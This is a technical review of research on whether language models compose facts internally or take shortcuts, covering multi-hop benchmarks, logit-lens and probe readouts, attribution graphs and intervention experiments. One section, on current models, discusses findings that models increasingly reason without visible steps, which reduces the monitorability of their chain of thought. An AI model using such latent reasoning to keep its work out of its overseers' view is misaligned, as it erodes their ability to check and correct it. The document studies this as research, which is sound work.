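Fine-tuning may store facts differently from pretraining, and filtering leaves an odd mix of questions. A test from January 2026 avoids both problems by chaining well-known facts in ways that have no purpose outside the test. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Another asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Rubidium's atomic number is 37, so the answer is the 1937 winner, Roger Martin du Gard.

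Some questions have three hops. One asks for the state flower of the US state whose number in the order of joining the Union equals Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod.

Tesla and radon surely appear together in some documents, but seldom in a way that would lead a model to connect them when asked about his age. Each kind of question also has many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would score less than 5%. The test leaves out descriptions that work almost like names, such as "the 17th US president". That phrase appears next to "Andrew Johnson" so often that a model might treat the two as the same thing, which would turn two hops into one.

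The models had to answer immediately. They did much better when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler after the question.

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, with filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions correctly, which was not far above guessing. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. Progress has not been steady, since Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4.

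These figures are shares of all questions, including those for which a model did not know one of the facts. Counting those questions probably makes little difference for the newer models. Opus 4.5's failures were in combining the facts, since it got 99.7% of the single steps right when asked about them separately and 96.8% of the full questions right when it could reason in writing.

### Why filler might help

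The filler contains no information about Tesla or radon, but each number adds a position where the model can do more computation. This may help because positions after the question can draw on the whole question, and because the model can attempt the same look-up at many positions at once. However, if the bridge entity appears in a late layer, filler can't send it back through the early layers, as writing "86" would.

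Repeating the question several times works about as well. The reason may be that every word in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy, so when the model processes "Mozart" again, it can use the rest of the question to determine which facts about Mozart are needed.

### Doubts about the Gemini scores

Google did not offer a way to turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. The test instead started the model's reply so that the next words should be the answer, and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. The requests went through OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to models from many companies. Gemini may sometimes have written out reasoning that OpenRouter did not return.

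This is unlikely to explain much of the score. Replies were limited to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, and raising the limit did not change the results much. Gemini also did no better than chance on four-hop questions, which should have been easy if it were writing out steps. The person who ran the test put the probability of a serious overestimate at a little under 10%. The unusual setup could also have lowered Gemini's score.

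### Where the difficulty lies

A related set of questions distinguishes recalling facts from using them to look up other facts. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that future models would still struggle to combine facts without writing out the steps. One of his test questions asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Leonhard Euler's age at death, which is 92 + 76 = 168. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered correctly in all 128 attempts.

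A model can answer by recalling the two numbers at the same time and then adding them. His harder question adds a step by asking for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The sum is 82, so the answer is lead. Gemini answered correctly 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4.5 failed all 128 times.

The same difference appeared across larger sets of such questions. Opus 4.5 gave the correct sum 86% of the time, but when it had to name the element with that number, it was right only 7% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89% to 36%. The two sets differ because the harder one leaves out facts about atomic numbers. But models know the order of the elements very well, so the results suggest that they have trouble using a number they have just worked out internally.

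Chaining look-ups is much easier for a model when the facts are in the prompt. Opus 4.5 was given tables listing every fact it might need. When the prompt was repeated, it correctly answered all the two- and three-hop questions and more than three quarters of the four-hop ones.

One weakness of the test is that scores depend heavily on the choice of facts. On a set of better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini fell from 60% to 53%. The test also uses few question patterns, and the intermediate result is usually a number, so the closest comparison in SOCRATES is with the year questions, on which the best models of 2024 scored about 6%. The questions and scoring differ too much to treat the rise from 6% to 60% as a measurement, but GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro were given the same 2026 test, and the gap between their scores is large.

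### Current models

Google and its competitors have released stronger models since that test. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* how well newer models solve mathematics problems without visible reasoning. It rated the problems' difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had reached about 6 minutes.

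These are estimates of difficulty, and mathematics problems don't test whether a model can recall a bridge entity and use it to find another fact. A model could become much better at latent calculation without becoming equally good at questions about Nobel Prize winners. But solving a 40-minute problem normally takes many dependent steps, so the 2024 scores of 6% to 8% probably don't describe a general limit on what models can do latently.

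Part of the improvement may come from better pretraining. OpenAI researchers report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models with lower perplexity reason better without written steps. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p_i)

Here p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The blog post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the same relationship.

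This looks different from 2024, when larger models were only slightly better at composing the facts they knew, but the two findings rest on different measures. Latent composability is measured only on questions for which a model knows both facts, so learning more facts does not raise it directly. A general measure of reasoning without written steps can improve because a model knows more facts, combines them better, or both.

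The OpenAI researchers also found that some changes in architecture improve reasoning without written steps. Draganover mentions press reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, the design that let small models use the same stored fact in either hop. If the reports are right, GPT-6 Astra could recall a bridge entity in a late layer and still use it for the second look-up, and the limits measured in LLaMA and GPT-J may not apply to it.

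## Identifying the route behind a single answer

A benchmark score is an average over many questions. A model that answers 60% of a filtered set correctly can probably compose facts, but it could still have reached any particular answer by a shortcut. To find out how a model reached one answer, researchers examine the hidden states from the run that produced it. They usually look for the bridge entity, and call the answer compositional if they find it and direct if they don't.

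### Looking for the bridge entity

Khandelwal and Pavlick did this in the study where they measured the compositionality gap. They used 18 two-step tasks. Some involve facts, such as going from a film to its director's birth year or from a park to its country's capital. Others involve words or numbers, such as finding a word's opposite and translating it into Spanish, or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result.

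Each prompt contained ten solved examples followed by a new item. In the film task, the prompt listed ten titles, each with a year, and then a new title such as *Cape Fear*. The right answer is 1942, the year its director, Martin Scorsese, was born. The researchers left any mention of directors or birth years out of the prompt to avoid pushing the model toward composing. They focused on a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, and on cases in which it answered each step correctly on its own and also got the two-step answer right. Twelve tasks had at least ten such cases.

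For each case, they applied the logit lens at every layer and at every position from the new item onward. They then took the best rank that the bridge entity reached anywhere and turned it into a reciprocal rank:

reciprocal rank = 1 / (best rank)

The value is 1 if the bridge entity's highest rank in the list is first, 0.5 if it is second, and 0.1 if it is tenth.

In the Spanish task, the bridge entity was visible in nearly every case. Given "bogus", for instance, "authentic" appeared before "auténtico". In the film task, the director was visible in almost no cases, although the model gave the right year in all of them.

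In 82% of cases across all the tasks, the bridge entity either reached the top two (a reciprocal rank of at least 0.5) or never entered the top ten (a reciprocal rank below 0.1). The figure was between 77% and 85% in four other models. Khandelwal and Pavlick conclude that models process these questions in two ways, one compositional and one direct.

The measure may exaggerate the split. Only ranks 3 to 10 separate the two groups, out of a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, so it isn't surprising that few cases fall between them. The researchers also looked only for the first token of each name, which for Scorsese would be "Martin". A model could represent Scorsese clearly without ranking "Martin" near the top, whereas "authentic" is an ordinary word and probably easier to detect.

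Across the 12 tasks, the visibility of the bridge entity accounted for only 22% of the variation in accuracy in a linear fit (r² = 0.22). With so few tasks, a link that weak could be chance. In many tasks, the bridge entity was also clearly visible when the model answered incorrectly.

A model might not use a bridge entity to answer even when the entity is visible, so the researchers ran interventions on pairs of tasks with the same first step, such as opposite-then-Spanish and opposite-then-German. For example, they could take a German run on "philosophical", whose opposite is "practical", copy a hidden state from the point where "practical" was most visible, and insert it into a Spanish run on "bogus". If the inserted state contains "practical" and the model uses it, the Spanish word for "practical" should become more likely.

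On average, the score for the original answer fell by 0.95, and the score for the Spanish version of the new opposite rose by 0.20. The rise is more informative because neither run would have produced that word on its own, so the model could only reach it by applying the Spanish step to the inserted opposite. The score for the German word also rose, by 0.24, so the state also carried some information from the German task.

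The effects were smaller in tasks that went from a product to its maker's headquarters or chief executive. They were larger when the bridge entity had been visible in the readout than when it had not, which supports the readout. In the arithmetic tasks, though, the inserted state mainly pushed the model toward the other run's final answer, so it may not have contained the intermediate number.

### When one fixed shift is enough

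Khandelwal and Pavlick also asked why a model would process some tasks directly. A model has an input vector for each token it reads and an output vector for each token it can produce. For some tasks, the same shift might turn every question's input vector into its answer's output vector.

A two-dimensional example shows how this could work. Suppose the input vector for Dallas is (1, 1) and the output vector for Austin is (3, 2), while Chicago is at (0, 3) and Springfield at (2, 4). Adding (2, 1) takes Dallas to Austin and Chicago to Springfield. A model that had learned this one shift could name both capitals without recalling Texas or Illinois. If Springfield were at (−2, 2) instead, Chicago would need a shift of (−2, −1). The average of the two shifts would be (0, 0), which would take neither city to its state capital.

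The researchers fitted the best single shift for each task on 100 examples, then measured how closely the shifted vectors pointed toward the correct answers on the remaining examples. The better the shift worked for a task, the less visible the bridge entity was (r² = 0.65). The average r² across five models was 0.66. The link was weaker when they used Patchscopes instead of the logit lens (r² = 0.30).

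This is a correlation across a small number of tasks, and nobody changed the vectors to see whether the route changed too. A good fit also doesn't mean the shift produces the right answer. The answers in the film task are all years, and the vectors for different years probably point in similar directions. A shift toward years in general could therefore score well without distinguishing 1942 from 1962.

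The prompts may also have encouraged direct processing. They paired ten films with ten years and never mentioned a director, so the results don't show how often models use direct processing when a question states both relations.

### Links between entities that never appeared together

Houston has the same state capital as Dallas, so the shift of (2, 1) works for both cities only if their vectors are close. If Houston were at (1.2, 0.9), for example, the shift would move it to (3.2, 1.9), which is still near Austin. The shift therefore works best if cities in the same state have similar vectors. In that case, the position of Dallas already carries information about Texas, even though the model never retrieves Texas as a separate step.

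Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, show how training can produce this kind of arrangement. They contrast two ways of storing which entities belong together. In associative memory, each entity has an arbitrary vector and a separate matrix W records the pairs that appeared together in training:

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

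Here Φ(u) is the vector for entity u, and the score is high only for recorded pairs. In geometric memory, the vectors themselves hold the information:

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ Φ(v)

Learning that Dallas goes with Texas brings their vectors closer together, and learning that Texas goes with Austin does the same for theirs. The vectors for Dallas and Austin can then end up close to each other, and get a high score, even if the two names never appeared together.

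The researchers tested this with about 50,000 invented entities, arranged in 10,000 chains branching from one central entity. A model learned every pair of neighboring entities. For three quarters of the chains, it also learned to name the first entity after the center when given the last one. On the remaining chains, whose first and last entities had never appeared in the same example, it reached 100% accuracy at this task, compared with 0.01% for guessing.

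Going back along the chain one entity at a time would take several look-ups, and training hadn't taught the model those intermediate steps. The vectors suggest an easier method. Entities in the same chain had clustered, so the model only had to choose, from the possible first entities, the one whose vector best matched the last entity's. The clusters formed even in models that learned only neighboring pairs. When the researchers froze the vectors to prevent clustering, models failed at the task.

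So a model can answer directly without having memorized the pair, and a co-occurrence filter misses this kind of shortcut. The shortcut could also extend to unfamiliar cases. For example, a model might link Muleshoe to Austin just because Muleshoe's vector lies among those of other Texas towns.

Real questions are much harder than these chains, however. The entities in the chains had only one kind of link, so closeness was enough to identify the answer. A model presumably represents Dallas as close to both Houston and Austin, so it needs the word "capital" to choose between them. A shift like the one in the earlier example could let it choose, but the evidence that geometric memory supports reasoning comes only from symbolic tasks.

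### Comparing bridge words with answer words

A second method of labeling single answers looks for words associated with the bridge entity, so the entity's name doesn't have to rank highly. *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) began by sorting two-hop questions that a model had answered correctly, of which there were 4,728 for LLaMA-2 7B.

One study put a question in the shortcut group if the model still answered correctly with the head entity or one of the relations hidden. It also included questions where replacing words with synonyms changed the answer, since this suggests that the model had memorized the wording. The shortcut group had 1,878 questions. A question went in the compositional group only if it passed all these checks, the model knew both single facts, and the model's written reasoning went through the expected bridge entity. Only 328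 questions qualified. More than half of the original questions were in neither group.

Next, they used attention knockout to see where the answer came from. Blocking attention from the last word to the head entity lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 40% to 50% in both groups, though the effect came slightly earlier in the network for shortcuts. As in Biran and colleagues' experiment, which used the same kind of blocking, this alone could not separate the two routes.

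The researchers then examined the hidden state at the head entity by applying the logit lens and keeping the 1,000 highest-ranked tokens. For each entity in the chain, they also built a list of related words from Wikipedia passages. The attribute rate (AR) is the share of the 1,000 tokens that appear on an entity's list. For the Eiffel Tower, the top tokens they show include "Seine" and "Lyon", which are related to France, although "France" itself is not among the tokens shown.

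Their measure, the attribute rate ratio, compares the rates for the bridge entity and the answer:

ARR = log(AR(bridge) / AR(answer))

A positive ARR counts as compositional, and an ARR of zero or below counts as a shortcut. In LLaMA-2 7B's compositional group, the average rate was 58% for the bridge entity and 38% for the answer, which gives an ARR of log(58/38), or about 0.42 with natural logarithms. In the shortcut group, the average rates were 5% and 35%, which gives log(5/35), or about −1.95.

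The answer's rate hardly differs between the groups, so the ratio mostly indicates whether the bridge entity's rate is above or below roughly 35% to 40%. The 5% is also surprisingly low, since passages about a country and its capital, for example, should share many words.

### What 90% accuracy means

Across eight models, the sign of the ARR matched the researchers' grouping for 89% to 92% of shortcut questions and 86% to 89% of compositional ones. These rates alone aren't enough to show that the sign can reliably label a single answer, because the two groups are very different in size.

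For LLaMA-2 7B, the method correctly labeled about 288 of the 328 compositional questions (88%). It also mislabeled about 182 of the 1,878 shortcut questions (10%) as compositional. So only 61% of the 470 answers it labeled compositional came from the compositional group. Calling every answer a shortcut would have been right 85% of the time, compared with 90% for the ARR. These figures leave out the questions that fitted neither group, which are presumably the hardest to label.

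The groups may contain errors, because a model that can answer with the head entity hidden has a shortcut available but might still compose when it sees the full question.

### Removing the bridge entity

Yang, Sun and colleagues also tested whether the bridge information affected the answer. They converted the hidden state at the head entity into scores for every token, lowered the scores of words related to the bridge entity, and converted the scores back. They slightly raised the scores of words related to the head entity to keep the total steady. The correct answer became much less likely in LLaMA-2 7B's compositional group and somewhat less likely in the 13B model's.

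The researchers conclude that the bridge information is decisive, but they report the test only for the compositional group. If the same change hurt shortcut answers just as much, it would be damaging the hidden state more generally. Some of the suppressed words may also relate to both the bridge entity and the answer, such as words that fit both France and Paris, so part of the drop might come from losing information about the answer.

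Another of their experiments is better evidence that the ARR measures something real. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on text in which head entities and answers appeared together, which should strengthen shortcuts. In the compositional group, the bridge entity's rate fell from 58% to 27%, while the answer's rate barely changed (38% to 37%). Calculated from these averages, the ARR falls from 0.42 to about −0.32, so the typical label would change from compositional to shortcut.

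### Conflicting documents

If the labels are right, they should help predict what happens when a document in the prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned. Like an edit to a first-hop fact, a document that places the Eiffel Tower in Italy should affect the compositional route but not the shortcut.

Yang, Sun and colleagues gave models misleading documents for questions the models had answered correctly, and accurate documents for questions they had got wrong. The table shows the share of questions in each group with a positive ARR, for one of the older models and the largest model tested.

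| Outcome | LLaMA-2 7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the right answer despite a misleading document | 23% | 15% |
| Switched to the wrong answer | 46% | 59% |
| Corrected a wrong answer using an accurate document | 74% | 83% |
| Still gave a wrong answer | 48% | 41% |

As predicted, answers were mostly labeled as shortcuts when the model ignored a misleading document and as compositional when it used an accurate one. But more than half of LLaMA-2 7B's misled answers were also labeled as shortcuts, even though the document should not have affected a pure shortcut.

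The pattern has other possible explanations. Facts about famous entities may be harder to override in a model, and the names of those entities also co-occur more often with the answers. An accurate document can also name the bridge entity, as in "The Rabbit Hole's producer is Nicole Kidman". If the ARR was measured with that document in the prompt, the name alone could have raised it.

### Bridge entities that a readout misses

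Both methods classify an answer as direct when they don't find the bridge entity in a readable form. But a model can use a bridge entity that a readout can't translate into words, as Ye and colleagues found in small models trained from scratch. Classifying an answer as direct could therefore mean that the model took a shortcut, or that the researchers looked in the wrong place, at the wrong layer or for the wrong word.

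*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how often this might happen. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one kind of information from hidden states, to predict the answers to single-fact questions from the hidden state at the entity's name. They then applied it to two-hop questions that three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters answered in written steps. They used the probe to look for the bridge entity at the head entity's last token, both in the question and in the model's first written step.

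In 32% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, the written steps named a bridge entity that the probe had not found. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models reached these answers by a shortcut. But a model that writes "The spouse of Hailey Bieber is Justin Bieber" must have retrieved Justin Bieber by the time it writes his name, though it may not have used him to answer the question. In these cases the probe seems to have missed the entity, or the model retrieved it just after the position the probe examined.

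The researchers checked the probe against the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a learned correction for each layer. The two methods agreed in 86% to 92% of cases. But the probe found the bridge entity in only 11% to 21% of cases, so in most of the cases where they agreed, neither method found it. If the tuned lens had found it equally often but independently of the probe, the two would still have agreed in 67% to 80% of cases. Both methods may also miss the bridge entity in the same cases, since both check the same positions and only for the first token of the entity's name.

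Readouts can also mislead in the other direction, by detecting a bridge entity that the model does not yet use. Ye and colleagues saw this early in training. A test based only on detecting the bridge entity would have labeled their models' processing compositional before the models could compose.

### Labels that depend on written reasoning

The ARR is also only partly independent as a check on a model's explanation. If a model's stated chain names Texas, a positive ARR for its answer adds evidence from inside the network, but the measure was itself validated partly against stated chains. Yang, Sun and colleagues chose their compositional examples partly by checking that the model's written reasoning named the bridge entity, then judged the ARR by how well it matched that choice.

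Their compositional group therefore contains no answers where the model composed internally but wrote something else. It could contain answers that came from an undetected shortcut and were followed by a correct explanation. The 90% accuracy doesn't show how the ARR would perform in either case, and these cases matter most when checking whether an explanation is true.

The calculation uses only hidden states, so it could still be useful if researchers tested it against labels from another source, such as interventions. Yang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning may not match the internal process. They included the check to reduce interference from other routes.

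### One label for each answer

Labeling an answer compositional or direct assumes that it came from only one route. Reciprocal rank and the ARR do not test this assumption, because both measure only signs of the compositional route, and researchers infer a shortcut when those signs are absent. If the bridge entity is visible, the answer is labeled compositional even if a shortcut also contributed to it.

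The attribute rates are consistent with this. Words related to the answer made up 38% of the top tokens in the compositional group and 35% in the shortcut group, so both groups had the information needed for a direct link. Similarly, Liu and colleagues used Patchscopes on two-hop questions that GPT-J had answered correctly. At the head entity, the answer became readable at layer 3.8 on average, slightly before the bridge entity at layer 4.4. The Patchscopes run may have done some of the look-up itself, but the early reading is hard to reconcile with the idea that the answer appears only after the model has recalled the bridge entity.

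An answer may have no single correct label when both routes contribute to it. Suppose the compositional route adds 3 points to the score for "Austin" and the shortcut adds 2, while "Houston" scores 4. "Austin" wins with 5 points, but removing either route would make it lose. If "Houston" scored only 1, either route alone would be enough for "Austin" to win. A readout that detected Texas would lead to the label "compositional" in both cases, even though removing the compositional route would change the answer only in the first.

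## Evidence that both routes run at the same time

A model could compose the facts for some questions and take the shortcut for others, or it could run both routes on the same question, with each adding to the score for "Austin". A dataset with a mixture of labels is compatible with either. To show that the routes run together, researchers need evidence that both contributed to the same answer.

### The Dallas question in Claude 3.5 Haiku

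Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for both routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin".

Their main tool is the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one output. Neurons don't work well as the units of this diagram because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder, described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, to substitute for the model's MLPs. It replaces the neurons with 30 million features, few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something recognizable, such as a city or a tendency to name a capital next. The researchers label each feature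 by reading passages that activate it.

To draw a graph, they run the prompt through the model and copy its attention patterns into the substitute. Wherever the substitute's activity differs from the real model's, they add a correction, which nobody can interpret. They then work out how much each active feature raises or lowers the later features and the final output. Finally, they delete the parts with little influence and manually group features with related meanings.

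In the compositional route of the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate features that favor naming a capital. The "Texas" and capital-naming features both lead to "say Austin" features, which raise the score for "Austin". The graph also contains the shortcut, a set of positive connections directly from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model performs genuine two-step reasoning, which "coexists alongside 'shortcut' reasoning".

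The graph describes a substitute model and might not match the real one, so the researchers tested it by intervening on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but hardly affected the features that favor naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead of Austin. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the features that favor naming a capital but left "Texas" largely unchanged.

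For the most informative test, the researchers first found the features for California by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. Then, on the original Dallas prompt, they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento". General damage to the network would be unlikely to produce that particular city, so the later layers must have used the state to choose a capital.

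The evidence for the shortcut is weaker. The interventions changed groups of features, not single connections, so none of them isolated the direct connection from Dallas to Austin. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features, for example, should weaken both routes. The direct connection could also be partly an artifact of the method. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can influence many later layers at once, which makes long connections more prominent. The graph could therefore omit a step that the real model performs in a middle layer, making two hops look like one.

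Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose the published examples from these successes. Even in these cases, they say, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model. The Dallas case shows that a model can have both routes at once, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

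### What removals and swaps can show

The invented scores from earlier also show why these tests are easy to misread. Composition adds 3 points to "Austin", the shortcut adds 2, and "Houston" always scores 1. The table includes a swap as well as the removals, and shows how the results change if the routes' strengths are reversed.

| Intervention | Composition adds 3, shortcut adds 2 | Composition adds 2, shortcut adds 3 |
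|---|---|---|
| None | Austin 5 | Austin 5 |
| Remove the compositional route | Austin 2 | Austin 3 |
| Remove the shortcut | Austin 3 | Austin 2 |
| Swap Texas for California | Sacramento 3, Austin 2 | Austin 3, Sacramento 2 |

Removing either route leaves "Austin" ahead but lowers its probability. When composition adds 3 to the logit for "Austin" and the shortcut adds 2, softmax gives "Austin" a probability of 98% against "Houston". Removing composition lowers it to 73%, and removing only the shortcut lowers it to 88%.

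When composition is stronger, the swap changes the answer to "Sacramento", even though the shortcut still adds 2 points to "Austin". So a successful swap does not rule out a shortcut. When the shortcut is stronger, the answer stays "Austin" after the swap, but composition still adds 2 points to "Sacramento". To detect composition in this case, a researcher would need to check whether the score for "Sacramento" rose, not just whether the answer changed.

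The result also depends on how strongly the researcher activates the replacement. If the shortcut is stronger but the researcher activates California at twice the strength of Texas, "Sacramento" gets 4 points and becomes the answer. A successful swap therefore shows that the model can use a state at that point in the computation, but not that Texas was the main reason for its original answer. Lindsey and colleagues needed stronger activation for some replacements that were not US states.

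Inhibition can exaggerate the importance of a route in a similar way. Lindsey and colleagues set features to a negative multiple of their usual value rather than just switching them off. In the example where composition adds 3 points, reversing the Texas features could subtract 3 instead, leaving "Austin" with −1 and "Houston" in the lead. The compositional route would then seem necessary, although the shortcut alone would have been enough.

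One measured result looks like the removals in the table. *ADAG* (2026) presents a method for automatically grouping the parts of an attribution graph and tests it on the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B. After the researchers steered (artificially changed the activity of) a group of neurons labeled "Dallas Texas", "Austin" was still the top answer with a probability of 53%, followed by "Oklahoma" with 22%. Steering a more general group, "state capitals broad", left "Austin" at 95%. The "Dallas Texas" group clearly mattered, but something else still supported "Austin". That could be a shortcut or information about Texas in neurons outside the group. The label covers both the head entity and the bridge entity, so the test can't separate the routes.

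Removing activity can also give a different result from replacing it. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, zeroing 12 selected neurons in a small Qwen model reduced its preference for the correct capital by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with values from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. The neurons behaved nearly the same way for every question, so the model needed them, but not for information specific to the country. A drop in the probability of "Austin" after inhibiting "Texas" features is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the model used Texas to find Austin.

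The same paper found that either of two separate groups of neurons could often produce the same change. In two-hop chains such as *The Lion King* to Simba to Scar, copying 12 neurons' values from the first-hop question usually made the model prefer the bridge entity, Simba. In 3 of 10 chains for Qwen3-1.7B and 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B, the 12 neurons contained two non-overlapping subsets that were each enough to do this. Both subsets could be parts of the same look-up, however, so they are not necessarily two routes. Such pairs were more common when the model only slightly preferred the correct answer, perhaps because many different changes can reverse a small preference.

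### From one prompt to a hundred

Researchers study so few prompts partly because annotating a single graph can take one or two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used GPT-5 mini to do the annotation. The model described each feature using examples of text that activated the feature, then sorted the descriptions into groups. This cost about five cents for each of the smaller graphs.

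They applied the method to 100 questions about capitals in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The bridge entity was a US state in 50 questions and a country in the other 50. GPT-5 mini found a group of features for the bridge entity in 97 of the 100 graphs. People checked the other three and found that GPT-5 mini had missed the features in two and that the third had none.

GPT-5 mini was given the question and the model's three most likely answers, so it may have mislabeled loosely related groups as the bridge entity. Patel and colleagues therefore tested whether the groups affected the answer. Setting a bridge group's activity to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling it made the correct answer more likely.

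Both effects also appeared on questions that Gemma had answered incorrectly. In many of these cases, the model had recalled the bridge entity, and a stronger signal would have helped. This fits the earlier evidence that models can retrieve a bridge entity without fully using it.

The main experiments don't measure the direct path from city to capital. They are good evidence that bridge features contribute to many answers, but they can't show whether a shortcut also contributed to those answers. In the invented example, suppressing Texas would lower the score for "Austin" by 3 points whether the shortcut added 2 points or none.

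*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a similar study of 50 state-capital questions in Llama 3.1 8B, using the model's own MLP neurons instead of features from a substitute model. The study found small sets of neurons for the intermediate steps, and steering them could change the answer. The compositional route in the Dallas graph is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of Anthropic's substitute model, but the direct connection doesn't yet have the same support.

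Lindsey and colleagues think that parallel routes are common. In their graphs, several mechanisms working at once were "the rule, not the exception". When they asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, for example, one pathway led from Jordan to basketball and another from the word "sport" to sports in general, and both raised the score for "basketball". The pathway from "sport" resembles a relation-object shortcut. But this impression comes from the prompts on which their method worked, and they did not count how many two-hop questions had both a compositional route and a shortcut.

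### When the answer appears before the bridge entity

If a model answered only by composing facts one after another, the answer should not become readable before the bridge entity. Liu and colleagues found that it does in many longer questions, and they call this layer-order inversion.

The clearest case on average was four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, where the answer became readable at the end of the question (layer 4.2) before the first bridge entity became readable at the head entity (layer 5.6). The order stayed the same after the researchers filtered out the least relevant Patchscopes outputs, although one filter reduced the difference to 0.2 layers. In GPT-J, the answer to four-hop questions became readable well after the first bridge entity (layer 9.5 compared with 5.4).

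On two-hop questions, the averages follow the sequential order, but many individual questions in Llama 3 do not. Among 258 two-hop questions for which both entities became readable, the answer became readable first in 37%. The share rose to 46% for three hops and 70% for four.

Some of these early answers may not come from a shortcut. Patchscopes output from early layers can be noisy and often contains common country or city names, which may match the right answer by chance. Even a real early signal might not affect the model's final answer.

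Liu and colleagues therefore tested its effect with an intervention. They ran each question normally, then ran it again with random noise added to the head entity's input vector. In a third run, they started from the normal question but overwrote the activity at one position and layer with the activity from the noisy run. The effect of this change is:

IE(i, l) = P_clean(answer) − P_patch(answer)

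P_clean is the probability of the correct answer in the normal run, and P_patch is its probability after the overwrite at position i and layer l. If the probability falls from 80% to 50%, the effect is 0.3.

In GPT-J, overwriting early layers near the end of the question had more effect than overwriting them at the head entity, and the difference grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the effect was much smaller near the end than at the head entity. The researchers describe early recall of the answer as an "intuition-like" signal that can bias the final choice without taking part in the earlier steps. They call this interpretation hypothesis-driven and tested only these two models.

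They also describe a model's prediction as a sum over possible paths. For a two-hop question, in the notation used earlier for the head, bridge and answer entities, their formula becomes:

P(e3) ≈ P(hop) · P(e2 | e1, r1) · P(e3 | e2, r2) + P(direct) · P(e3 | direct) + other paths

P(hop) and P(direct) are the weights of the compositional route and direct recall. If both are above zero, both routes contribute to the same answer. But Liu and colleagues use the formula to explain their approach and don't estimate the weights. Their intervention can't be used to estimate them either, because adding noise to the head entity also damages any bridge entity the model retrieves from it.

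The formula adds probabilities, while the Dallas example adds scores before softmax. Adding scores is closer to how a transformer works, since each layer adds its output to the same vector. Either way, the answer can appear early through one route and still gain support from the other. Layer-order inversion therefore counts against a strictly sequential account, but not against composition.

### Answers that survive a missing step

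Liu and colleagues cite an earlier result as another problem for the sequential account. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024), Yao, Zhang and colleagues reported that GPT-2 and TinyLLaMA could still answer a two-hop question after the researchers deleted the first hop's wording from the prompt, leaving the fact stored in the model. The equivalent for Dallas would be to ask for "the capital of Dallas" and still get "Austin".

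If the model gives the same answer when a step is missing from the question, this shows only that a shortcut may be available, as with Biran and colleagues' similar check for guessable questions. The model might fill in the missing step, taking "the capital of Dallas" to mean the capital of Dallas's state.

Yao and colleagues also point out that some pairs of relations amount to a single familiar one. For example, the language of a person's hometown is usually their mother tongue. A model could have stored the person's mother tongue as one fact, which would be a shortcut even if the person and the language rarely appeared together. The researchers illustrate the deletion with one case and don't say how often it worked. They found the effect much weaker in an aligned model, meaning one trained further to behave as people want.

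The same experiment offers some evidence for composition. Yao and colleagues identified which attention heads and MLPs each question needed by removing connections and checking whether the correct answer became less likely. The two-hop questions used 83% of the components needed for the first fact and 70% of those needed for the second. Ju and colleagues found an overlap of only about 3%, but they counted single neurons. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, so two questions can use the same MLP but different neurons within it. None of these percentages measures how often a model composes.

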